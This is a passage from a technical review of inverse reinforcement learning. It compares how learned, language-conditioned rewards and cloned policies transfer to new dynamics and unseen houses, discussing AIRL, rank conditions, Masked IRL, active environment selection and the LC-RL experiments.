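|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
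| State-only reward from AIRL | 130.3 |
| Policy copied by GAIL | −58.8 |
| State-only reward from an older adversarial method | −43.4 |
| Action-dependent reward from the older method | −44.8 |

Training on the learned reward achieved about 41 percent of the score achieved with the true reward, while the copied policy didn't move the ant forward at all. The older method's results are weak evidence about transfer because it had already learned poorly with the undamaged body. The two versions of AIRL provide better evidence because they differ only in what the reward may depend on.

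Arnob repeated the maze and ant tests with a state-only reward and a different learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience and so needs less practice. Over ten runs, his agents solved the altered maze with widely varying results and failed on the damaged ant. Agents trained on the true reward averaged 1,089 with the damaged body, compared with 2,430 with the intact one, so the damage itself did not cause the failure. Arnob suggests that the leg sizes in the original test may have favoured the original method. His agents also started from the policy they had learned before the change, and he notes that such a policy explores little.

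Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame the learning algorithm instead. They recommend recovering the reward with an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from the current policy's actions, and then training a policy on that reward with soft actor-critic. They tested this combination in three transfers between mazes and two to altered ants, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. In all five, it performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while rewards learned with soft actor-critic did poorly, which fits Arnob's failure on the ant.

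They attribute the poor rewards to noise from a correction factor, the ratio of the current policy's probability of an action to that of the policy that collected the data. This explanation is less convincing than their experiment, because the soft actor-critic updates in Arnob's program contain no such ratio.

### Replacing the condition on the dynamics

Zhang and colleagues also criticize decomposability as too restrictive and hard to check. Let P be the matrix of probabilities that the optimal policy leads from one state to another in one step, I the identity matrix, and |S| the number of states. For discount factors close to 1, they propose the condition

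rank(P − I) = |S| − 1.

The condition is that any function of the state whose expected value never changes from one step to the next must be constant. The paper argues that large environments almost always satisfy this. When each row of P holds random probabilities that sum to 1, one singular value of P − I is 0 and the rest lie near 1, which gives the required rank. The paper's simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree.

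Random matrices of this kind describe a house poorly because they let the agent jump from any state to almost any other, whereas a step in a house leads to an adjacent tile. Zhang and colleagues extend the result to a limited number of obstacles and leave heavier restrictions to future work.

The condition also isn't sufficient. The black and white floor satisfies it, because the agent can get from any tile to any other, but a reward with the wrong scores on both colours still fits the demonstrations perfectly. Their proof averages the equation for r′ − r over the expert's actions, which discards the requirement that the equation hold for each action separately. The original proof uses that requirement to tie the values of f together. Their experiments still support the advice on learning algorithms, but the rank condition can't replace decomposability.

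### Why there is no general guarantee

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that inferred rewards can fail under new dynamics. The proof lets the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state, without assuming that the true reward is simpler, so it is consistent with the theorem about state-only rewards.

A reward that depends on an action's result can go wrong in a new house. The expert's behaviour depends only on each action's average reward over its possible results in the training house. In the hallway, going left never leads to the kitchen during training, so a reward of 100 for that transition fits the demonstrations as well as a reward of −100. In the new house, going left can lead to the kitchen, and the agent's behaviour then depends on a reward that no demonstration influenced. More demonstrations in the same house would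 not resolve this ambiguity, but the paper cites earlier work that reduced it by combining information from several environments.

A state-only reward removes this freedom because it gives the kitchen the same score however the agent gets there. The designer then has to assume that the true reward also depends only on the state. The demonstrations from one house can't confirm this assumption, since the log-policy reward fits them equally well.

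The theorem also assumes that the learner has the right model of the expert. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* points out that this is rarely true when the expert is a person. For example, most methods assume that people discount later rewards at a constant rate, but behavioural research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, with a rate that falls as the delay grows. The LC-RL experiments avoid this problem by using a program as the expert.

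Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem covers only new dynamics over the same states. An unseen house also has new states, and a reward network that misclassifies a sink as a fruit bowl will send the agent to the wrong place whether or not the network takes the action as an input.

### What a state-only reward leaves out

LC-RL's network doesn't take the action as input, so it can't store a score for "turn right" in a particular hallway and therefore can't represent the log-policy reward. A state-only reward suits the commands Fu and colleagues chose, such as "go to the cup", because they specify only a goal.

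A state-only reward suits other commands less well. Slamming a door and closing it gently both end with a closed door, so a reward that depends only on the result can't distinguish them. It also can't directly represent the effort an action takes. If an expert takes a detour because pushing open a heavy door uses a lot of battery power, a state-only reward can account for the detour only by giving a low score to the places beyond the door. The agent will then avoid similar places in a house where the doors are light.

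A designer can add the missing information to the state, for example the agent's speed or its last action. Adding speed is usually safe, but adding the last action makes the state-only reward depend on actions again, so the reward may merely repeat the policy. These additions are not enough for instructions about the order in which to pass landmarks, which need a reward for whole routes.

LC-RL had a related difficulty with tasks that required moving an object. Fu and colleagues found that a common mistake of the learned rewards was to reward the agent for reaching the destination without putting the object down. The network can only reward views in which the object is in its new place, not the act of putting it down, and it has no separate input for whether the agent is holding anything.

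Restricting the reward to states can also make imitation harder when the environment stays the same. When Fu, Luo and Levine tested AIRL without changing the environment, the state-only version scored 891.9 on a running task called Half-Cheetah, compared with 1,839.8 for the action-dependent version. On a swimming task the scores were almost equal, at 136.4 and 139.1. The large gap on Half-Cheetah could be due to the missing penalty for effort or to a harder optimization problem. In Arnob's comparison of four variants on the undamaged ant, a state-only reward gave the best imitation, although he ran each variant only once.

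### Marking the features that matter

A reward that doesn't depend on the action can still depend on the wrong parts of the state, such as the table under the bowl instead of the goal. *Masked IRL* uses the general knowledge of a large language model to work out which parts of the state matter for the instruction. The model can infer that "stay away from the laptop" is about the laptop, even if the demonstrations also happen to keep a certain distance from the table.

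In the test task, a robot arm hands over a coffee mug in a scene with a table, a laptop and a person. The state consists of 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its orientation, and seven for the locations of the person, the laptop and the table. For each instruction and demonstration, GPT-4o produces a mask m, with a 1 for each number that matters and a 0 for each that doesn't. For "stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop.

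Training then adds a penalty to the usual maximum-entropy loss:

L = L_IRL + λ Σ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾, ℓ) − r(s, ℓ)|

Here ℓ is the instruction, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state after the program adds random noise to its j-th number. The sum runs over the states in the demonstrations and over all 19 numbers, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For example, if shifting the person's recorded position lowers the reward for "stay away from the laptop" from 0.8 to 0.3, the penalty is 0.5λ. Shifting the laptop's position adds no penalty, however much the reward changes. An earlier version of the penalty, in *Masked Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Language Conditioned Reward Learning* by Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and Bobu, squared the difference, which penalizes large changes more heavily.

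A simpler approach is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero before they reach the reward network. That works well with perfect masks, but if the language model wrongly marks the laptop as irrelevant, the network cannot learn to avoid it. With a penalty, the demonstrations can still outweigh a mistaken mask. In the experiments, zeroing the inputs did poorly with masks from the language model, while the penalty still helped.

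The simulated users cared about up to five things: the orientation of the mug and the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. For each, they could want more, want less, or not care, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 different preferences once the case of caring about nothing is excluded. The networks trained on 40 preferences and then briefly on 30 new ones. The test measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two unfamiliar trajectories, with objects in new positions. *Masked IRL* reports results up to 15 percent better than earlier language-conditioned methods. A version of LC-RL needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match it.

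That version differs considerably from the original LC-RL. It uses the same 19 numbers instead of images, a pretrained language encoder, and sampled trajectories instead of an exact planner. Both methods use the same network, so the comparison isolates the effect of the masks well, but the factor of 4.7 may not hold for houses.

The method can also clarify vague instructions before it makes a mask. If the user says only "stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points to infer what the user was avoiding. It found the right meaning in 76.4 percent of cases. *Masked IRL* evaluates the resulting masks by precision (the share of marked numbers that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant numbers that are marked).

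| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Clarified by the language model | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

With clear instructions, the language model's masks included everything that mattered, along with some irrelevant things. This is the safer kind of error, because an unnecessary 1 in the mask only leaves the reward unprotected against one distraction. Clarifying a vague instruction made the masks more precise but slightly lowered their recall, so they occasionally left out something important.

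Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences by guiding a real robot arm by hand. The researchers then used each learned reward to choose a trajectory from a fixed set for preferences not seen in training, and measured how much less true reward it earned than the best trajectory in the set. This shortfall was 44.8 percent smaller than for LC-RL with masks from the language model, and 59.4 percent smaller with perfect masks.

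These results cover new preferences and new arrangements of familiar objects. The robot and its dynamics stayed the same, and the experiments included no cloned policy, so the results don't show whether a masked reward transfers better than a policy. The masks require a state whose parts a language model can name. The labelled images in LC-RL nearly meet this requirement, so one could mask whole classes of object in the same way. With photographs, a program would first have to find the objects.

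## Choosing the environments in which the expert demonstrates

To avoid assuming that the true reward depends only on the state, researchers can ask the expert to perform the same task in two environments with different dynamics. If the dynamics differ in the right way, only one reward fits both sets of demonstrations, apart from an added constant.

### What one environment leaves open

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a formula for every reward that fits an expert perfectly. Choose a number v(s) for each state, in any way at all. The reward

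r(s, a) = log πᴱ(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

then makes the expert's policy πᴱ the best one for an agent with the entropy bonus. Setting every v(s) to 0 gives the log-policy reward, which only repeats the policy. Any other choice adds potential-based shaping.

An environment with 20 states and five actions has 100 rewards to learn, one for each action in each state. Even unlimited demonstrations leave 20 degrees of freedom, one per state. The differences between reward functions that fit the demonstrations form a subspace, so adding two of these differences, or multiplying one by a number, gives another difference that can't be detected from the demonstrations.

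The subspace depends on the dynamics T, because shaping learned under one set of dynamics generally stops cancelling under another.

The same dependence makes a second environment useful. Its dynamics produce a different subspace, so a wrong reward can fit both experts only if its error lies in both subspaces. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposed using this by having an experimenter rearrange a maze between demonstrations. It found that a small number of environments is enough if the experimenter can choose them freely. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proved that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if they meet a condition it calls "value-distinguishing". Rolland and colleagues turned this condition into one that a program can check.

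### Two rooms that change places

Suppose a house has only two rooms, a kitchen on the left and a bathroom on the right. The agent can go left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an outer wall. The expert mostly goes left, either because it likes the kitchen or because it likes going left. A demonstration in a second house with the rooms swapped shows which reason is right, because only an expert that likes the kitchen goes right there.

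The rank condition makes this argument general. Let v be the undetectable error in the first house and w the undetectable error in the second, with one number each for the kitchen (K) and the bathroom (B). A wrong reward fits both experts only if the two errors change every reward by the same amount. With γ = 0.9, that gives four equations:

- Left from the kitchen: v(K) − 0.9v(K) = w(K) − 0.9w(B)
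- Right from the kitchen: v(K) − 0.9v(B) = w(K) − 0.9w(K)
- Left from the bathroom: v(B) − 0.9v(K) = w(B) − 0.9w(B)
- Right from the bathroom: v(B) − 0.9v(B) = w(B) − 0.9w(K)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives v(B) − v(K) = w(K) − w(B). Subtracting the third from the first gives v(K) − v(B) = w(K) − w(B). Both can hold only if v(K) = v(B) and w(K) = w(B), and the first equation then makes all four numbers equal. The only remaining error adds the same constant to every reward.

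The rank of a system of equations is the number of independent equations in it. Here the rank is 3, because the fourth equation follows from the other three. With |S| states, there are 2|S| unknowns, and the equations never determine the constant, so the highest possible rank is 2|S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues prove that two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the system has this rank. If the second house were a copy of the first, the rank would be only 2, and more demonstrations would not raise it.

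In their tests, fairly small differences between the two experts were enough to satisfy the rank condition. In a grid of 100 tiles, it held when one expert's moves had a random result 40 percent of the time and the other's 20 percent. It also held when the dynamics were the same and only the discount factors differed.

Some ambiguities in the reward remain however many environments the expert demonstrates in. If the state includes the weather, which no action can influence, a reward that adds 5 on rainy days leads to the same behaviour as one that doesn't, so no expert's choices can distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless because the agent can't affect the weather in the new environment either. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for transfer to a particular new environment, which is that an expert there must add no information beyond what the earlier experts supplied.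 In a grid with random wind, they never recovered the full reward, but four experts under different winds were enough to produce optimal behaviour under any other wind.

### When the rank condition is misleading

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows the expert's exact policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows what can go wrong when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations.

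In their example, the expert earns a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Under the first dynamics, it lands in state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does. Under the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 changes it very slightly. The two environments look quite different, and the rank condition holds. However, the expert has almost no control in either, so its actions look almost random. A reward with the opposite sign, which penalizes state 1, fits the demonstrations nearly as well as the true one.

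A third environment lets the agent choose whether to remain in state 1. Solving the soft equations shows that an agent with the true reward chooses to stay about 66 percent of the time, and an agent with the reversed reward only 36 percent. Demonstrations reveal a preference only if the expert's choices affect what happens.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with angles between the two subspaces of undetectable errors. The first of these principal angles is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant. The second, θ₂, is zero if the subspaces share another direction, and small if they nearly do. Their result for two experts is that the loss in any new environment is at most

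ε = ε̂ / (C sin²(θ₂/2)).

Here ε̂ measures how far from optimal the two experts appear under the learned reward, and C is a constant that depends on the problem. The value of sin²(θ₂/2) is 0.5 at an angle of 90 degrees and about 0.0076 at 10 degrees, so the same error in fitting the demonstrations allows a loss about 66 times as large at 10 degrees.

The formula shows which quantities matter, but it is little use for predicting an actual loss. For the usual entropy bonus, the factor multiplying ε̂ includes the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). With four actions and γ = 0.9, this part alone is 4¹², or nearly 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, and stress that they describe the worst case.

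A second result shows that a reward learned from one expert transfers approximately to dynamics close enough to the expert's, where closeness means that even the largest angle between the two subspaces is small. This gives some support to the hope that a reward will still work on a slightly slippery carpet. The guarantee for larger changes is weak. For 100 states, four actions and γ = 0.9, the paper's simplest bound on the sine of the largest angle is 45 times the size of the change in the transition matrix. Locking a single door changes that matrix by at least 1.4, so the bound is far greater than 1 and uninformative, because no sine exceeds 1.

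A test of the two-expert result used a windy grid, with one expert facing a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds increased the angle between the two environments, and the learned reward transferred better to a grid with a south wind and to one with the actions swapped. Each expert supplied between a thousand and a million demonstrations, compared with ten per task in LC-RL.

### Letting the learner choose

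Demonstrations take a person's time, while moving a wall in a simulator takes little effort, so it makes sense to choose the environments carefully. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) let the learning program choose them. One example is a maze with three goals and some lava. If the maze is fixed, the expert always walks to the nearest goal, and the learner never finds out about the other two. Putting a wall in front of that goal makes the expert walk to another one, which shows the learner where it is.

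Their program keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and repeats three steps:

1. For each available environment, find the policy with the smallest expected loss, averaged over the rewards that are still plausible.
2. Request a demonstration in the environment where even this policy has the largest expected loss.
3. Update the distribution with the new demonstration.

This rule ignores uncertainty that has no practical consequences. If two plausible rewards disagree about a room that no good route enters in any available environment, resolving the disagreement would waste a demonstration. The rule also tends to choose mazes that the expert can solve, because all policies do about equally well in an unsolvable maze, so the expected loss there is close to zero.

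In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) instead choose environments by how much information a demonstration would give about the reward. For each set of dynamics, their program calculates how much the best behaviour would change if the reward changed slightly in each possible direction. It adds up this information over the demonstrations it already has, then requests the next one under the dynamics that supply the most information in directions where it has little.

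The calculation depends on the current estimate of the reward, which is poor at the start, so the full method goes through the available dynamics in turn for a while before choosing among them. For this version, Villin and colleagues prove that the largest loss on the available dynamics falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many dynamics are available. New dynamics can add a further error if they depend on parts of the reward that none of the available ones reveal. A better set of environments can reduce this error, but more demonstrations don't.

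### A reward from one environment did worse than a clone

Villin and colleagues compared these methods on randomly generated problems with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a training set of ten dynamics, or from one of the ten. They then tested the result on 1,000 unseen dynamics and recorded the worst loss.

The two main types of training set were uniformly diverse, where every pair of dynamics differed to a similar degree, and arbitrarily diverse, where some dynamics were nearly redundant and others very unusual. The table gives the worst-case loss (lower is better), multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

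| What the agent learned | Uniformly diverse set | Arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, dynamics chosen actively from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, dynamics chosen actively after taking turns | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward, dynamics taken in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, dynamics chosen by expected loss | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Policy, robust imitation (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Policy, cloned in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
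| Reward, learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

The reward learned in one environment did worse than the cloned policy on both types of set. This contradicts the simple claim that rewards transfer better than policies. The experiment's design favoured the reward, because the program computed a new optimal policy for each set of test dynamics, whereas the clone used the same policy everywhere.

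This can happen because the demonstrations don't determine every number in the reward. A method that by chance returned the log-policy reward would have done about as well as the cloned policy, but other rewards that fit the same demonstrations can do worse, because the planner also optimizes their errors.

With demonstrations from all ten dynamics, the order reversed. Taking them in turn reduced the reward's loss on the uniformly diverse set from 18.18 to 3.15. Policies also benefited from variety. RIME, which trains a single policy on demonstrations from varied dynamics, had a loss of 4.91, far better than the clone and much closer to the best rewards. Much of the improvement on this set therefore came from varying the demonstrations rather than from learning a reward.

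On the arbitrarily diverse set, varying the dynamics by taking them in turn gave a loss of 19.59, barely below the clone's 20.01, because many demonstrations came from dynamics that added almost nothing. Active selection reduced the loss by about a third, to 12.63. It concentrated on dynamics that resembled many others and on the most unusual one. On the uniformly diverse set, active selection chose nearly the same demonstrations as taking turns would have, so it improved little on that approach.

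RIME did worse than the clone on the arbitrarily diverse set, perhaps because no single policy works well under conflicting dynamics. This part of the comparison puts policies at a disadvantage because, as in the mazes with the green star, the state is only a label, so a policy receives no information about which dynamics apply.

Choosing environments actively from the start gave the best results, though the proof doesn't cover this case. Villin and colleagues conclude that their initial phase, which took up a third of the demonstrations in these experiments, is longer than necessary.

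### Why an unsolvable maze can help

In a second experiment, the program could choose among 100 mazes of 49 tiles with randomly placed walls. The agent could move in four directions or wait, and each of three goal tiles had a different reward. Active selection from the start reached the same worst-case loss after 20 demonstrations that taking turns reached after 100. The experiment measured this loss on the training mazes, so it shows faster learning but does not test transfer to unseen mazes.

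The program often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. In a solvable maze, the expert walks straight to a goal, which doesn't show whether the tiles on the way are also rewarding. When walls block every goal but the rest of the maze is open, Villin and colleagues' simulated expert moves uniformly at random. This behavior shows that all the tiles it can reach are equally good, which rules out many wrong rewards at once. Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule would tend to avoid such mazes, because the choice of policy makes almost no difference there.

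This advantage depends on the model of the expert. Maximum-entropy IRL predicts random wandering when nothing is worth reaching, but a person locked in a room and unable to reach the fruit bowl might stand still, look for a hidden door or complain. A program could mistake standing still for a preference for the tile the person stood on.

### Comparisons, and data from the new environment

Other kinds of feedback besides demonstrations can also reduce the ambiguity. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider a teacher who knows the true reward and wants to convey it with little effort. Their program first picks environments that rule out different wrong rewards, then picks feedback within them. The teacher can demonstrate, compare two trajectories, correct a trajectory or stop the agent.

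When feedback was limited to five pieces in one environment, demonstrations ruled out the most rewards, because each one implies that the expert's action was at least as good as every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out more, because they can also rank two poor options, while a demonstration shows only what is best. For example, if the kitchen is the best place to leave a cup, demonstrations may never show whether the hallway or the bathroom is second best, which an agent needs to know in a house where the kitchen is locked.

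Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous, so comparisons don't remove the need for varied environments. In their experiments, the program's choices led to lower losses in unseen environments than spreading the same budget evenly.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the new environment is already known and the agent has recorded some movements there, though not an expert's. It resolves the ambiguity by convention rather than with a second expert, for example by setting the reward of one particular action in advance. If that convention doesn't match the true reward, more data won't correct the mistake.

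Hao and colleagues study how errors made while learning the reward affect planning in the new environment. The usual approach, which LC-RL follows, is to learn the reward first and then freeze it, so every error carries over directly into the new plan. Hao and colleagues instead learn the reward and plan in the new environment together, which cancels the largest effect of one kind of error, the failure to fit the equations of the first environment exactly.

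They tested this in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight possible treatments. With 2,500 expert episodes, solving the problems together reduced the squared error in the estimated values of the new environment's states from 83.4 to 6.7. The loss of the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so the agent chose almost equally good treatments either way.

### From tables of states to houses

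Like the theorem about state-only rewards, this theory assumes that all environments share one list of states, so the rank condition doesn't directly apply to two houses with different floor plans. Villin and colleagues also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows a known model. None of these experiments includes instructions. Strictly, each command has its own reward and would need its own set of sufficiently different environments. A network that shares its weights across commands may need fewer, because learning what "kitchen" means in one task also constrains the rewards for other tasks, but the theorems don't cover this.

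LC-RL's reward depends only on the state, which already removes much of the ambiguity that a second set of dynamics would resolve. The remaining ambiguity is mostly between things that occur together, such as a bowl and the table it always stands on. Rearranging the walls doesn't resolve this, so the training data must include a house where the bowl is somewhere else. As in general, a new house is informative if the rewards that are still plausible would lead to different behaviour there.

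For a network that works on images, variety has a second benefit that the theory leaves out. Two houses with identical floor plans but different furniture have the same dynamics, so by the rank condition the second house adds nothing. However, it shows the network new bowls, tables and beds, which the network needs to recognize the goal in a house it has never seen. Moving one wall changes the dynamics but adds few new images. When training on more houses improves transfer, the improvement could come from the new dynamics, the new images or both. Fu and colleagues trained on many houses at once, so their results combine the two effects.

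As future work, Villin and colleagues suggest a way to bring active selection closer to working with such networks. The last layer of a reward network usually computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so a program could treat those outputs as the known features and calculate how much information each candidate house would add. The program would need the best policy for the current reward in every candidate house, which LC-RL's planner can compute if it has a map of the house.

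## Comparing the reward with a cloned policy when the new house is mapped

In a 2019 paper for the machine learning conference ICLR, Fu and colleagues compared LC-RL with a cloned policy, using an exact planner that had a map of each new house. In houses absent from the training data, planning with LC-RL's reward succeeded on 36.4 percent of tasks, and the cloned policy on 8.5 percent. This result is the original evidence for the claim that language-conditioned rewards transfer better than policies when the agent works from images. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison favoured the reward in several ways.

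### The tasks and the methods

The houses come from SUNCG, a collection of 45,622 three-dimensional interiors that people designed on a computer. Fu and colleagues divided some of them into grids and created 1,413 tasks, using 76 layouts and 14 objects. In the 697 navigation tasks, the agent must reach a room or an object. In the 716 pick-and-place tasks, it must pick up an object and put it somewhere else. The agent can pick up any object within a metre, even without facing it.

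A preset grammar generates the commands, which all have the form "go to X" or "move X to Y". As in the demonstrations, the agent has 30 steps to finish, and every method receives the labelled images instead of photographs.

The training set contains 1,004 tasks. Another 236 use the same houses but combine objects and places in new ways, and the last 173 use new houses. Fu and colleagues don't state how many new houses there are. If the tasks are spread evenly over the 76 layouts, each layout has about 19, so the 173 tasks would come from only about nine houses.

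The experiment compared five methods:

- Cloning trains a policy on the optimal action probabilities, which Q-iteration computes for each training task.
- AGILE trains a classifier to recognize when an agent has reached the goal, with a policy that learns by trial and error, and uses the classifier's output as the reward.
- GAIL with an exact planner trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from that of a planned policy, and also uses its output as the reward.
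- LC-RL infers the reward from 10 demonstrations per task.
- Regression on the true reward trains a network to reproduce the correct scores directly.

The last method needs the correct scores, which nobody has in practice. Fu and colleagues included it to find out how well a reward network could do without having to infer anything from demonstrations.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. The last column is the rate in new houses divided by the rate on training tasks.

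| Method | Training | New tasks | New houses | Share of training success kept in new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 | 21% |
| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 | 84% |
| GAIL with an exact planner | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 | 42% |
| LC-RL | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 | 54% |
| Regression on the true reward | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 | 76% |

### Weak learning and poor transfer

A low score in new houses can mean that a method never learned the tasks well, or that what it learned doesn't transfer. The last column separates these causes by showing the share of training success that each method kept. Cloning had both problems, since it solved only 40 percent of the training tasks and kept a fifth of that success in new houses. The share is misleading without the scores. For example, AGILE kept 84 percent of its success mainly because its training score was so low.

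If the clone had kept 54 percent of its training success in new houses, as LC-RL did, it would have solved about 22 percent of the tasks there. By this estimate, the clone's weak training performance accounts for about 14 of the 28 percentage points between it and LC-RL, and poor transfer accounts for the rest.

The two kinds of task give very different pictures, however.

| Method | Navigation, training | Navigation, new houses | Pick-and-place, training | Pick-and-place, new houses |
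|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 61.6 | 17.2 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| AGILE | 40.9 | 30.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GAIL with an exact planner | 73.5 | 35.4 | 59.4 | 23.5 |
| LC-RL | 69.7 | 39.4 | 63.8 | 32.1 |
| Regression on the true reward | 85.0 | 62.3 | 87.0 | 70.6 |

On navigation, the clone was eight points behind LC-RL in the training houses and 22 points behind in new ones. If the clone had kept the same share of its training-house success as LC-RL did, it would have reached about 35 percent in new houses, close to LC-RL's 39. Most of the 22-point gap therefore came from the clone transferring less well. On pick-and-place, the clone had learned little in the training houses and failed every task in new ones, so these tasks provide little evidence about how well a competent policy transfers.

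LC-RL's success rates on pick-and-place and navigation differed by six or seven points on training tasks and in new houses. On new tasks in the training houses, it did better at pick-and-place, with 56.7 percent against 47.8 percent for navigation. These results fit poorly with Fu and colleagues' statement that success was much lower on pick-and-place than on navigation, which they attribute to rewards that failed to require putting the object down.

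The methods that learn a reward can also fail for reasons that the clone's results don't isolate. The planner finds the best route for any reward, so a failure must come from the reward or the command. Some commands are ambiguous, such as "Go to the bed" in a house with two beds. This ambiguity may be one reason why even regression on the true reward failed on 14 percent of the training tasks.

Regression lost about a quarter of its success in new houses, even though it had learned from correct scores, because goals are harder to recognize among unfamiliar arrangements of furniture. LC-RL lost almost half of its success. The gap between the two grew from 19 points on training tasks to 29 in new houses, so errors from inferring a reward from demonstrations matter more in an unfamiliar house.

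### Equal in training, unequal in new houses

LC-RL and GAIL with an exact planner both succeeded on 66.9 percent of training tasks, and their success rates differed by two percentage points on new tasks in the same houses. In new houses, LC-RL was eight points ahead. Both methods used the same maps and planner there, so unless the gap is due to chance, it must come from the rewards.

This is probably because the two rewards fit the training houses equally well but differ on places found only in a new house. Fu and colleagues expected GAIL to do worse because its classifier does not correspond to the true reward.

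Suppose the expert in the hallway from earlier enters the kitchen nine times in ten and the bathroom once, and the policy has learned to do the same. The best classifier then outputs 0.5 for both rooms. LC-RL's reward is still log 9 higher for the kitchen than for the bathroom, because without that difference the computed agent would no longer choose the kitchen more often.

GAIL's classifier can't have reached this extreme in the experiment, since planning with its output still solved two thirds of the training tasks. But its scores depend on which policy it last competed with. If that policy lingered in corridors, the classifier would have learned to score corridors low, which could keep the agent away from a bowl at the end of a corridor in a new house. Scoring actions instead of places is a less likely cause, because the project page by Fu and colleagues describes the GAIL rewards it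 displays as state-only.

The size of GAIL's disadvantage is uncertain. The eight-point gap corresponds to 14 of the 173 tasks. If the tasks were independent, the gap's standard error (how far chance typically moves it) would be about five points. Tasks in the same house are not independent, which increases the uncertainty, but testing both methods on the same tasks reduces it. Fu and colleagues averaged three runs but did not report how much the runs varied.

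The reported totals are also slightly inconsistent. LC-RL's total for new houses matches its two separate rates only if about 41 percent of the tasks are pick-and-place, while GAIL's requires about 60 percent, even though both methods should have been tested on the same tasks. Weighting the two kinds of task equally gives 35.8 percent for LC-RL and 29.5 percent for GAIL, which narrows the gap to about six points. The evidence that LC-RL's reward transfers better than GAIL's is therefore only suggestive. The 28-point difference between LC-RL and the clone is more than six standard errors by the same rough calculation, and neither problem comes close to explaining it.

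### The planner had already seen every room

Only the planner had a map of the new house. Suppose the agent starts in a bedroom and the fruit bowl is in a kitchen at the other end of the house. The reward network has already scored the views in the kitchen, and the planner's map shows which door leads there. The clone receives only the views from its own tile. If nothing in the bedroom indicates where the kitchen is, even a perfect policy has to search for it within 30 steps.

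On navigation tasks in the training houses, AGILE's reward led to success 40.9 percent of the time, compared with 61.6 percent for the cloned policy. In new houses, AGILE succeeded on 30.6 percent of tasks and the cloned policy on 17.2 percent. Although AGILE had learned a poor reward, planning with it in a mapped new house worked better than applying a policy without a map, which indicates how much the map helps.

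This could mean that even a poor reward transfers well, or that a planner with a map often succeeds with almost any reward that scores rooms and furniture above bare walls. Running the same planner with a reward network that receives the images but not the instruction would help to decide between these explanations. Its success rate would measure how often the planner reaches the right place without the instruction, and only a higher rate with the instruction would be evidence that the meaning of the words had transferred.

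The planner also hides small errors in the reward. In one example on the project page, the command is to move the fruit bowl to the bathroom. The learned reward is high in the bathroom once the bowl is there, but slightly raised around the bowl's original position too. If the bathroom gives 1 per step and the original position 0.05, with γ = 0.99, an agent that takes 15 steps to reach the bathroom and stays there collects about 12 over the 30 steps. An agent that remains by the original position collects 1.3. The planner compares the totals and chooses the bathroom. An agent that has to find these rewards by exploring may never learn about the larger one.

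### Why the clone did badly in houses it knew

Fu and colleagues trained the clone on exact action probabilities, an advantage over LC-RL, which had to learn from 10 demonstrations per task. Too few examples therefore can't explain why the clone solved only 40 percent of the training tasks. Fu and colleagues suspect that learning across many houses is harder for a policy, because it must connect the words of a command such as "move the cup to the bathroom" with the layout of each house.

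A more specific explanation is that the expert knew things the clone couldn't observe. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) calls this mismatch the "imitation gap" and notes that such demonstrations lack exploratory behaviour. An expert who knows where the bowl is doesn't check rooms for it, so the clone never learns to search.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove what happens to a clone in this position. Let o be an observation, and let S be any state that produces it. With unlimited training and a sufficiently flexible network, the cloned policy is

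π(o) = E[πᴱ(S) | observation is o].

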